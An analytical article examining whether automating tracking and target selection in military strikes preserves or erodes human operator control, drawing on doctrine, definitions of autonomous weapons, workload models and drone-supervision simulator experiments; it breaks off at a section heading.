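# Human involvement in AI-assisted lethal targeting: does automation reduce or preserve operator control?

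## What the operator does in a strike and what automation takes over

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Most of this work happens before anyone fires, and it involves intelligence analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders. The person who releases the weapon is often the last of many people involved. Over roughly the past decade, armed forces have given software a growing share of the work, especially finding and tracking objects, which analysts used to do largely by watching video. People disagree about whether this has increased or reduced human control over attacks, and the answer depends heavily on which person and which part of the work is being considered.

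The volume of strikes has also changed. According to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, counter-terrorism campaigns involve a planned operation every few weeks and some improvised ones each day, while large-scale war may involve hundreds of targets a day. The paper cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

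Military staffs distinguish deliberate targeting, in which they find and study a target days or weeks ahead, from dynamic targeting, in which they find the target too late to include it in the plan. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staffs normally plan deliberate strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead, while they may have to complete every step of a dynamic strike in minutes. The steps are essentially the same, but dynamic targeting leaves less time for them, so saving time should matter most there.

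### One strike, step by step

Take an invented case: a surveillance drone catches a truck-mounted rocket launcher pulling out of a barn. US forces deal with a target like this in six steps, which they call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (The wording followed here predates a 2026 revision, which, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), added a definition of "target custody" and still treats dynamic targeting as a process.)

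Commanders decide beforehand what to look for and where, and an analyst finds the truck by spotting something in the video that fits. At this point the truck is only a possible target. Software now does much of the spotting. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), an international lawyer at Exeter, regards target discovery as a prime use for machine learning because it depends on comparing more data than analysts can get through. The US military's Project Maven, for example, uses image recognition to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite pictures.

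To fix the truck, staff turn more sensors on it and establish what it is and its exact location. They identify it by its shape, its electronic emissions, and whether it answers a friend-or-foe signal. Software can match those features against a stored profile of a launcher, or check whether separate sources agree. Sari cites reports of an Israeli system that checks whether a flagged telephone number is located at a particular address. He thinks judging how far to believe a piece of intelligence is harder to automate.

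A crew then tracks the truck by steering the camera, handing the target over from one aircraft to the next and updating the estimate of how long it will stay within reach. If they lose it behind trees, they may have to fix its position again, or even find it again. Software that recognises the same object from one video frame to the next can take over most of this work and follow far more objects than a crew could. Tollast and colleagues describe Israeli databases that track and update thousands of targets, though that sounds closer to keeping records current than to following a truck on camera.

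Approval happens in the fourth step, called "target". Staff in the operations centre check the truck against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a suitable weapon and ask whoever holds the authority for permission to attack. The US Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps. The air commander or someone well below may hold the authority; for very sensitive targets, ministers may hold it. Software reportedly helps to rank targets at this stage, and some targeting specialists hope that it will also catch mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps. A person still formally gives the permission.

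In the engage step, the operations centre confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. The operator then aims and releases the weapon and, with many weapons, guides it. Software can do the guiding instead. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has interceptor drones that fly and attack by themselves after the operator selects an incoming attack drone and gives the order. Lock-on is the moment when a weapon's software takes over tracking a designated target.

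Last comes assessment. Sensors return to the spot, and analysts judge whether the launcher is out of action and whether to strike again.

Automating these steps did not require recent AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all without an operator's input during the engagement. But navies have used it and similar guns mainly against missiles and aircraft, mostly where no civilians are nearby. It could not carry out the same sequence against a truck outside a barn.

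### Tracking, selection and approval

People often confuse three activities when they argue about automation. Target tracking is following the location of a known object or person over time. Target selection is deciding to attack a particular object or person, which includes checking that the target is what people think it is. Approval is the authorised decision that the attack may go ahead. In the truck example, tracking is keeping the camera on the truck, selection is judging that it is a launcher and worth hitting, and approval is the commander's permission.

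Tracking software may locate a truck to the metre without detecting whether it carries rockets or food. So a claim that a machine "only tracks" can be true and still leave open who selected the target, and how carefully.

Selection also happens in stages. In NATO's deliberate process, according to Sari, staff narrow a pool of candidates by applying political, operational, legal and intelligence-quality criteria in turn. Even after approval, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. She also found that selection runs through several phases, often far from any weapon, and that intelligence staff arguably do some 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting.

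"The operator" is therefore usually several people. For this dispute, the term has to cover anyone who selects, approves, supervises or can stop an attack. The Pentagon defines an operator more narrowly, as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The two definitions are close for an armed drone, because the crew that spots the truck may also be able to attack it. The US Air Force accepts that in such cases the target and engage steps may be completed without lengthy coordination. In a large headquarters, the definitions differ much more. Software that saves an hour for the analyst following the truck does not give the lawyer or the commander an extra hour unless somebody reorganises the work.

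Tracking and target selection are different tasks, but tracking can inform selection. Air Force doctrine lists both an unbroken track and a refined identification as results of the track step. A person who watches a vehicle for half an hour sees who gets in, where it stops and what is unloaded. An operator who leaves the watching to automation may miss some of this information.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

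A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons. By definition, a person must make at least one decision between its output and an attack. An autonomous weapon system needs no such decision. Pentagon policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, defines one as a system which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly describes weapons that select and engage "one or more targets without human intervention".

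Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator". Since the same text defines an operator as a person, the change seems to matter little. More importantly, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon that can select and attack targets without further input is autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

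The word "select" is the weak point in all these definitions. Suppose an operator sends a weapon to look for armoured vehicles of a certain type, and it finds one and attacks. Sari points out that one can say the person and the machine selected the target together, because the person chose the type of vehicle and the machine chose the particular one, or that the machine selected it alone. He argues that the second description works only if one leaves out the person's part in the selection.

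The other common vocabulary describes whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, no attack happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person intervenes after activation. Just Security's 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and treats "on the loop" as closest to its operator-supervised one. These are working labels with no agreed legal standing. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the directive's 2023 update at the Pentagon, calls the requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

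Even within the Pentagon, "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. Bloomberg reporters saw an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. According to their account, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision describes current "human in the loop" practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A person who approves a strike proposed by software is in the loop if the phrase means approving actions, but arguably not if it means initiating them.

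Three cases show how little one can infer from the labels about a person's contribution.

The operator of the Ukrainian interceptor, who selected the target and gave the order, is in the loop. So is an officer who confirms an alert after software has found and identified the target and put it at the top of a list. Sari describes both kinds of involvement in current practice, where some automated processes inform a decision but leave it open, while others may reduce it to confirmation.

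The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, which is a larger role than "on the loop" implies.

The third case is a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone to the petrol station and its software then chose the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed this account. If it is right, people were out of the loop when the software chose that point, but they had already made the decision to attack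 a petrol station, which was surely the larger one.

### Two claims, and what would count as involvement

Supporters of automation argue that automatic tracking gives operators more time to select targets, because they no longer have to hold a camera on the truck and can study what it is and what surrounds it. They also argue that operators who can still watch the target can choose how involved to be, leaving easy cases to the software and stepping in when a case is doubtful. Critics answer that the saved time goes into more and faster strikes, and that approval becomes a formality. Ekelhof writes that automation might increase human control by giving a better picture of the battlefield, or lead to an unacceptable loss of control, depending on how armed forces introduce it.

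The presence of a person doesn't settle whether automation reduces or preserves operator control, and states have argued for years over the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Answering the question requires something more concrete, and three measures are enough.

The simplest measure is time per decision, or how long a person has for one target. Total time freed is a poor substitute because if tracking software saves an analyst half a shift and the number of targets doubles, the analyst may have no more time for each one than before.

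An officer who sees the drone's video, the underlying reports and the grounds for the identification can check the machine's answer against them. Extra time does not help an officer who sees only a location and a score, because that officer has nothing to check the answer against.

The last measure is the power to change or stop the attack, which requires both authority and a working technical means. A junior analyst, for example, may see an error but have no right to halt the attack. In earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US drone that attacks by diving into its target, an operator did most of the piloting but had to give up control in the final dive. After that point, a person may still be watching but unable to intervene. The second claim therefore requires a weapon that still accepts commands and enough time to send one, as well as a live picture.

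Operators may have all of this and still use it badly. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst accepts the label "launcher" even though the video plainly shows something else. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's output when they would do better to accept it.

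## Where the time saved on tracking can go

With the time that automatic tracking saves, operators can study each target for longer, handle more targets, do the same work with fewer colleagues, or attack sooner. Whoever sets the pace of strikes and the size of the staff chooses among these, and that is normally a commander rather than the operator.

### An hour of an operator's time

In a hypothetical case, an operator handles 6 targets an hour, which allows 600 seconds for each. Tracking takes 480 of those seconds and selection takes the other 120. Software then takes over all the tracking.

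| | Targets per hour | Operator's tracking time per target | Selection time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 | 480 s | 120 s |
| After, same number of targets | 6 | 0 s | 600 s |
| After, five times as many | 30 | 0 s | 120 s |
| After, ten times as many | 60 | 0 s | 60 s |

The operator has more time for each selection than before if the rate is below 30 targets an hour, and less if it is higher. At 12 targets an hour, the operator would have 300 seconds for each, so a commander could truthfully report twice as many targets and more than twice as much time on each one. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same headquarters, up to a point.

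The other two uses leave selection time unchanged. One operator could handle the 30 targets that five used to share, with 120 seconds for each, but this would remove four people who might have noticed a mistake. Or an operator could keep to 6 targets and decide on each after 120 seconds instead of 600, so that the attack comes eight minutes sooner.

The example favors automation in two ways. First, it leaves out what an operator learns about a target by tracking it. At 30 targets an hour, the operator spends as long selecting each target as before, but looks at it for two minutes in total instead of ten. Second, the example assumes that the tracking software needs no supervision. If the operator spends 60 seconds per target checking that the software is still following the right vehicle, the break-even point falls from 30 targets an hour to 20, and 60 targets an hour leave no time for selection.

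Researchers who worked on these systems in the 2000s expected the time saved to go toward controlling more drones or firing sooner. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, wrote that automating lower-level tasks would give a supervisor "more time to control a greater number of UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones). *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* links the same research to a military interest in reducing staff, since a single drone then needed several operators. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, expected decision aids to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. These are design aims for future systems, and a commander could still use the time differently.

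### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers have long described automation with a ten-step scale, published by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, that runs from fully manual to fully automatic. Each step up gives the machine a larger role and the person a smaller one. Anyone who describes targeting software this way has partly assumed that automation reduces control before looking at any evidence.

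In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, a US system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which automates the first three stages heavily but leaves people in control of the fourth. In the truck example, following the truck on camera belongs to the first two stages, choosing to attack it to the third, and releasing the weapon to the fourth.

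"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000) suggests that designers could automate the information stages almost completely with few drawbacks, especially if the software is reliable. For decisions involving lethal force or safety, it recommends only moderate automation, in which a person helps work towards the decision and also makes it, rather than only giving final approval.

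The reasoning is that an information tool leaves the raw data in view, so the operator still has to judge each option. A decision aid does that for the operator, who may stop looking for options it has not listed. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add the paradox that the more reliable an imperfect aid is, the less often operators see it fail, and the more likely they are to follow it when it does.

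This supports the case for automating tracking and leaving selection to people, provided that the software only tracks, a limit it can easily exceed. In one experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, a list of possible attacks with the relevant distances counted as information, while a list in order of priority counted as the lowest level of decision automation. By that standard, software that follows ten trucks and puts the truck most likely to be a launcher at the top of the screen is already helping to select the target.

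### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, software proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. Under management by exception, it notifies the operator of an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. Cummings and Mitchell place these at levels 5 and 6 of the ten-step scale. They correspond roughly to a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

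One step on the scale makes a large difference when an operator falls behind, because attacks wait for approval under management by consent but go ahead unexamined under management by exception.

Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones. In its most automated version, the software armed and fired a drone's weapon by itself once the drone had reached its assigned target within the scheduled time. A coloured box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand to let the operator veto the action. The operator in the invented example needs four times as long for selection. An operator can catch a glaring error in 30 seconds, but to catch a subtler one, they must have examined the target before the box appears. This was possible in principle in the simulation, because the assigned targets were known in advance and a timeline showed each drone's next 15 minutes,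 but it would not be possible for a target that software had found only a minute earlier.

Supervision also changes the kind of mistake people make. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a study for the US Air Force's staff college, Olson (2000) observed that as pilots moved from flying aircraft to supervising automated systems, they took fewer wrong actions but more often failed to act when they should have. Under management by exception, the attack goes ahead if the operator fails to act.

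Consent gives better protection, but only if operators withhold it when they should. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, found that airline pilots often failed to notice when an action they were about to approve conflicted with their instructions or goals, especially under time pressure. Olson and Sarter attributed this partly to poor system feedback and partly to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the system would do next. An officer approving a strike from a location and a score would have both problems.

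### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Roboticists estimate how many robots a person can supervise with a quantity called fan-out (FO). It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

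Once software does the tracking, each of the invented operator's targets needs 120 seconds of attention and can go without it for the other 480, so the formula gives a fan-out of 480/120 + 1, or 5. Five streams of 6 targets an hour make 30, which is the break-even point in the table. The two figures agree because fan-out is the number of vehicles that fill all of the operator's time. An armed force that uses fan-out to set staffing levels has therefore already decided to spend the saved time on more targets.

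Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula gives too high a number because vehicles have to wait for attention. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need help at once, one of them queues. A drone also waits when the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong, which can happen through overload but also through boredom. Adding this waiting time (WT) gives:

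FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each target in the invented example waits 40 seconds in a queue and another 80 seconds before the operator notices it, fan-out falls from 5 to 3. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the correction lowered the estimate by between 36 per cent (under management by exception) and 67 per cent, mostly because of problems that operators had not noticed. Waiting can only lower fan-out, but the size of the correction was estimated from just 12 participants. Even the corrected figure is an upper limit for identical, independent drones, and Cummings and Mitchell did not offer it as a forecast.

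According to Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, the older formula has another flaw. Neglect time combines how long a robot can manage alone with how long people actually leave it alone, and Perkins found that separating the two predicted performance better. For example, a drone that needs a look every two minutes gains little from an operator who checks every five. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups lets one person supervise more of them, but see and direct each one less well. With a swarm of armed drones, the operator would be less able to check what a particular drone is about to hit.

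For lethal targeting, though, the main weakness of fan-out is that it depends on how "acceptable" performance is defined. If the operator approves each target after 10 seconds instead of 120, the original formula gives a fan-out of 480/10 + 1, or 49. Nobody can tell from the ratio alone whether a force that reports more drones per operator has better software or more careless approvals.

### When an operator can stop an attack

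An operator has a real power to stop an attack only if there is time to use it:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act + time to transmit < time left before impact

The link to the weapon must also hold until the command arrives. If the weapon stops accepting commands before impact, as the earlier Switchblade 600 did in its final dive, the operator has only until then to intervene.

Suppose a weapon is 40 seconds from impact. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 15 to judge it, 3 to give the command and 2 for the command to arrive. That makes 30 seconds, and the operator can stop the attack. If the operator is busy with another target for the first 20 seconds, the total is 50 and the attack goes ahead. The weapon, the link and the operator's skill are the same in both cases. A power to stop that works in a demonstration with one weapon may therefore fail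 when the same person is supervising ten. (Real stopping times vary widely between weapons, and a later section deals with them.)

The time an operator takes to notice and judge is the hardest to reduce, because it depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. An operator who has followed the truck for ten minutes already knows what is normal, while one who turns to it from another task first has to work out what is going on. Cummings and Mitchell call this delay cognitive reorientation and could not measure it separately. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its design guidance that people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that reducing their active involvement may slow their response in an emergency. Automatic tracking may therefore lengthen the time an operator needs to stop an attack, even though it frees time elsewhere.

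A person can also notice the problem in time and still have no working way to intervene. In 1994 the crew of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally set the autopilot to climb while they were trying to land, and the aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft and their hands on the controls, but Olson recounts that they could not work out why it was resisting their inputs, and that its design at the time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing against it.

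How a system responds to a lost link matters as much as how often the link fails. If the weapon needs the operator's consent after launch, losing the link prevents the attack, but if the operator can only veto the attack, it will proceed unless the designers have programmed the weapon to abort when the link fails.

Fan-out and the time condition do not account for whether the operator is allowed to refuse, or for the consequences of refusing. If only the commander may cancel a strike, an analyst who sees a mistake must first persuade the commander, and the time this takes must be added to the left-hand side of the inequality.

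The burden of refusing can be just as important. Suppose, in another invented example, that approving takes one click while refusing requires five minutes of written explanation. At 60 targets an hour, each refusal uses up the time for five other decisions. Blame can also discourage refusals. Let R be the penalty an operator expects for refusing a good target, for instance if the launcher later fires on friendly troops, and B the penalty for approving a bad one. An operator who considered only these penalties would refuse only when the probability of a mistake was above R/(R + B). That threshold is 50 per cent if the penalties are equal and 80 per cent if R is four times B. In the second case, the operator would knowingly approve some targets that were more likely than not to be mistakes. Real operators also have consciences and legal duties, but a commander who wants them to use their veto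 has to consider both penalties.

### Choosing how involved to be

Supporters of automation also argue that operators can choose how closely to involve themselves. Researchers call this adaptable automation, in which the operator sets how much the machine does. In adaptive automation, the system changes that level itself, for example when a critical event occurs or when the operator's performance or heart rate suggests overload.

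Adaptable automation lets the operator decide when the automation steps in, which could leave more time for doubtful targets. Suppose the operator with 30 targets an hour spends 20 seconds on each one to sort the easy cases from the doubtful ones. Sorting takes 600 seconds, which leaves 3,000. If 6 of the targets are doubtful, each can have another 500 seconds, over four times the 120 seconds it would get if the hour were divided equally. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo compare the operator to a supervisor who delegates tasks to a team. Deciding when the automation steps in should also make its behaviour more predictable for the operator.

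But sorting takes effort, and the result depends on how well the operator does it. A doubtful target that looks easy gets 20 seconds instead of the 120 it would get if the time were divided equally. If 20 of the 30 targets are doubtful, each gets only 150 seconds beyond the first 20, and most of the advantage disappears. The operator could save the 20 seconds by letting the software flag the cases it is unsure of, but then nobody would properly check a target that the software had misidentified with high confidence.

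Managing their workload can distract operators from their task. In one version of the four-drone simulation, software warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested delaying some strikes. Cummings and Mitchell report that these operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note more generally that letting operators choose the level of automation, known as adaptable automation, adds to their workload, while letting the system choose makes the system less predictable. They regarded the early evidence for adaptable automation as promising but did not know whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress, when a targeting operator would need them.

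One remedy is for operators to specify before a mission which tasks the software should take over and under what conditions, as a US Army helicopter crew could with an experimental system called the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. This moves those choices to a quieter time, but it also means deciding about a target before anyone has seen it, and the rules can cover only situations that somebody anticipated.

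People may also change how involved they are even when the system isn't designed for it. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) asked people to guide three simulated robots to a series of goals in a maze, expecting them to attend to each robot in turn. When that became too much, the participants spread the robots out and ignored any goal that was far from all of them. This sensible way of coping supports the view that people can manage their own attention. But under management by exception, the system attacks any target the operator ignores, whereas an ignored goal in the maze stays where it is.

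Supporters of adaptive automation argue that an overloaded operator may be the last person to realise that help is needed. Critics reply that a system which changes its own behaviour can leave the operator unsure who is doing what, and Goodrich and colleagues warn that unnecessary changes could cancel out the benefit. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, performance measures may also take anything from tens of seconds to many minutes to show that an operator is struggling. At 60 seconds per target, several decisions could pass before the system responded. Parasuraman and colleagues advised that early systems should either ask permission before taking over a task or announce that they will do so unless overridden. This brings back the choice between consent and exception, and gives a busy operator one more message to answer.

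The objection is stronger when the task is target selection. An adaptive system that takes over selection whenever the operator is overloaded would reduce human involvement when attacks are most numerous. The alternative is to slow the flow of targets until the operator can keep up. Operators in the four-drone simulation could ask to postpone a strike, but someone else decided whether to grant the request and always refused when the deadline was close.

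## Simulator experiments on dividing work between operator and machine

Researchers have tested several of these arrangements in drone and cockpit simulators by varying how much of the work the software did. Most of the experiments described here date from 2005 to 2013, before current AI, and used simple or simulated software, so its accuracy does not indicate how well the image recognition that armed forces use now performs. The experiments are more useful for understanding people, especially where their attention goes when a machine takes over one of their tasks.

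In the older experiments, the researchers also set the number of targets, so operators could not use the time they saved to carry out extra strikes. These experiments therefore test the argument for automation under the conditions most favorable to it.

### Four armed drones

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reported the experiment behind the four-drone simulation, run at MIT for Boeing. Twelve people took part, nine of them serving US Air Force officers or members of an officer training corps. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised two 30-minute missions with 19 targets each. Events forced the operator to revise the plan 7 times in the quieter mission and 13 times in the busier one.

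Three people used each of four versions of the software. The manual version listed deadlines and arrival times in a table. The second showed the same information as a coloured timeline, and the third added the warnings of busy periods and suggested delays. In these three versions, the operator gave every order to arm and fire. The fourth fired automatically under management by exception.

No version used management by consent, which Ruff and colleagues had tested with simulated drones in 2002. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reports that operators performed best under management by consent, probably because manual control didn't lighten their workload and having only a veto left them too little involved.

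In the MIT experiment, operators with automatic firing left their drones waiting for attention the least and showed the best grasp of the current situation. In the busier mission they scored significantly higher than the group with warnings and suggestions, but not significantly higher than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain that these operators had fewer actions to perform and so had more time to watch their screens, which is a small-scale example of the argument for automation. But they were no better than the others at anticipating what would happen next. They also took about as long as the manual group to answer questions in a chat window, which suggests they had little spare mental capacity.

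The most serious errors were attacks on targets that headquarters had already withdrawn from the list. The summary of the experiment calls these friendly targets. A red message and a sound announced each withdrawal. Operators made one such attack in the quieter missions, out of a nominal 24 chances, and seven in the busier missions, out of a nominal 36, so the rate rose from about 4 per cent to about 19 per cent.

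The same summary reports more wrongful attacks under management by exception, which is true compared with the other two timeline versions, but the manual group made the most. With eight attacks spread over four groups of three people, these differences mean very little. If the versions were equally safe, chance would produce differences at least this large nearly nine times in ten (p = 0.878). The increase in wrongful attacks during busier missions was statistically significant (p = 0.034). The busier missions had the same number of targets as the others, so the extra errors came with more frequent changes of plan rather than more strikes.

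Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the two groups erred for different reasons. The manual operators were very busy and often had little time between the order to abort and the deadline for firing. Those with automatic firing became complacent. They readily changed the drones' routes, which they saw as their own job, but were reluctant to interfere with firing, which they saw as the machine's.

Operators correctly canceled an attack 13 times. Although the system was built around a last-moment veto, they used the veto box only 5 of those times. The other 8 times, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, even though this took more steps.

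The scoring helps explain how management by exception could do well overall despite the wrongful attacks. An average target was worth 45 points and attacking a withdrawn one cost 45 points, so an operator could make up for a wrongful attack with one more correct attack. Anyone who thinks killing the wrong people is worse than missing a target would want a different scoring system, which might change how the versions rank.

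The experiment did not measure time spent on selection, since headquarters had already chosen the targets and the operators never had to judge what a target was. Wrongful attacks are the closest thing to a measure of accuracy, but avoiding them required operators to notice and obey an order, which is easier than spotting a civilian truck.

### Pilots who flew while software handled the targets

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) reversed the division of labour at issue here. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulated aircraft by hand while software took over some or all of the targeting. Hancock calls the flying task "tracking", meaning keeping the aircraft on a marked path, not following a target.

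The pilots also watched five lights and four gauges and corrected any that strayed from normal. About once a minute a cube, sphere or pyramid appeared on the ground, and the pilot or the computer had to find it, identify its shape and fire the matching weapon. In the manual trials the pilot did all of this. With partial automation the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. With full automation the computer also fired.

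Hancock reports that pilots flew more accurately with partial automation than with none, and most accurately with full automation. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation, when they still had to fire the weapon themselves, averaging 3.28 seconds against 3.81 under full automation. He takes this as some support for keeping the operator involved. The difference is small, and neither time differed significantly from the time under manual control.

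People did one task better when software relieved them of another. By analogy, an operator who no longer has to steer a camera should have more attention for selecting targets. Hancock could not test this directly, since targeting was the task he automated. He collected no data on the pilots' own targeting under full automation, and in the other trials they made so few mistakes that the results could hardly differ. He also did not measure selection time separately. Contrary to his prediction, the pilots' workload ratings did not differ between conditions, though he thinks the shorter manual trials may have hidden a difference.

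Hancock also made the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. Under full automation, the pilots missed this error only once when counting correct hits. But they knew he would ask them for the count, and they had to remember only six targets over six minutes. An operator checking the thirtieth target of a shift, who doesn't expect to be asked for a count, has less reason to keep watching.

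### Target recognition that switches on when the operator struggles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested automation much closer to target selection. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground robot. They had to identify targets the drone had found, help the robot past obstacles, answer radio messages and press a key whenever a unit moved on the map.

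In some missions they did everything by hand. In others, target-recognition software took over the identification halfway through. With fixed automation, it always did so. With adaptive automation, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four movements on the map. The results for the second half of the missions (with workload rated once, at the end) were:

| | By hand | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
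|---|---|---|---|
| Map movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

All differences between the columns were statistically significant except the one between fixed and adaptive automation on the questions. People who no longer had to identify targets used the freed attention to keep up with the wider situation. This is probably the best experimental support for the argument that automation helps operators stay informed.

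Identifying a target is part of selecting it, though, so the software did some of the work that supporters want to leave to people. Parasuraman and colleagues did not analyse identification in the second half of the missions, because the software handled it. The results therefore show that awareness improved and workload fell, but not whether operators would have caught a wrong identification. Even with adaptive automation, operators missed about two in five movements on the map.

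An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 16 people and no automation, shows how easily an operator can miss a change in a live picture on the screen. Participants noticed 35 per cent of movements while working with the drone, but only 13 per cent when a flashing bar drew their attention to the robot at the same moment.

The advantage of adaptive over fixed automation is harder to interpret. The software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed ones, so people in the two conditions received nearly identical help. Yet people noticed 15 percentage points more of the movements with adaptive automation. It is not obvious why, but the main reason can't be that adaptive automation helps only those who need it, because almost everyone got the help.

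*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises US Air Force Research Laboratory experiments in which one person supervised several simulated drones and analysed their images. In two experiments, adaptive automation of the image task outperformed fixed automation. In a later experiment, one group had automation that changed with their performance and another had automation that changed on a timer. The two groups, 24 people in all, did not differ significantly. The earlier benefit may have come from the change itself, perhaps because it kept people alert, but 24 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

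### Letting the operator choose

The Air Force laboratory also compared adaptive automation of the image task, in which the system sets the level of automation, with adaptable automation, in which the operator sets it. Operators did slightly better on a separate task of detecting changes when they set the level themselves. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that deciding how much to delegate may itself keep operators alert. But operators also took slightly longer on the image task when they set the level, apparently because they spent the extra time managing the software. The image task resembles checking a target.

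Participants settled on different levels. More extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which they had to respond only to veto the software's recommendation, while less extraverted participants tended to choose a level at which the software needed their consent. Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation as very strong. They do not report how often people changed level during a mission, or whether they did so for harder images.

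If personality largely determines how closely operators involve themselves, two officers could give the same target very different scrutiny. That would weaken the argument that operators will leave easy cases to the software and step in for doubtful ones. A commander could require operators' consent for every target, but they would then no longer choose how closely to involve themselves.

Other experiments at the laboratory tested assumptions behind automating one stage of the work and leaving the next to people. In one, participants assigned tasks to drones and then planned their routes. They completed both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload again favoured similar levels, and Ruff and Calhoun think that people lost track of what the software was doing when the levels differed.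 The levels also differ when highly automated tracking is followed by selection largely by hand. The same problem may not arise there, because nobody in these experiments tracked or selected a target for attack, but designers would need to check.

Automation can also slow operators down. In the first experiment with this simulation, people took longer to plan routes with a high level of automation because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid. In a later experiment, some people using a high level of automation stopped checking carefully and missed a routing error that followed a series of correct answers. Checking imperfect software can therefore use up the time it saves, but operators who trust it without checking risk missing its errors.

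A short delay can also be useful. When operators switched from one drone's camera to another's, an experimental display zoomed out to show the surrounding area and then zoomed in on the new view. This delayed the new picture by several seconds but helped them decide where to point the camera next. A force that wanted the fastest possible switch would be tempted to remove the delay.

In another small experiment at the laboratory, people sketched a drone's future flight path on a map, usually in less than a minute. The laboratory estimated that this took 90 per cent less attention than flying the path would have. Ruff and Calhoun, like Cummings and Mitchell, expected operators to spend the time saved on other drones.

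### The Air Force's DASH trials

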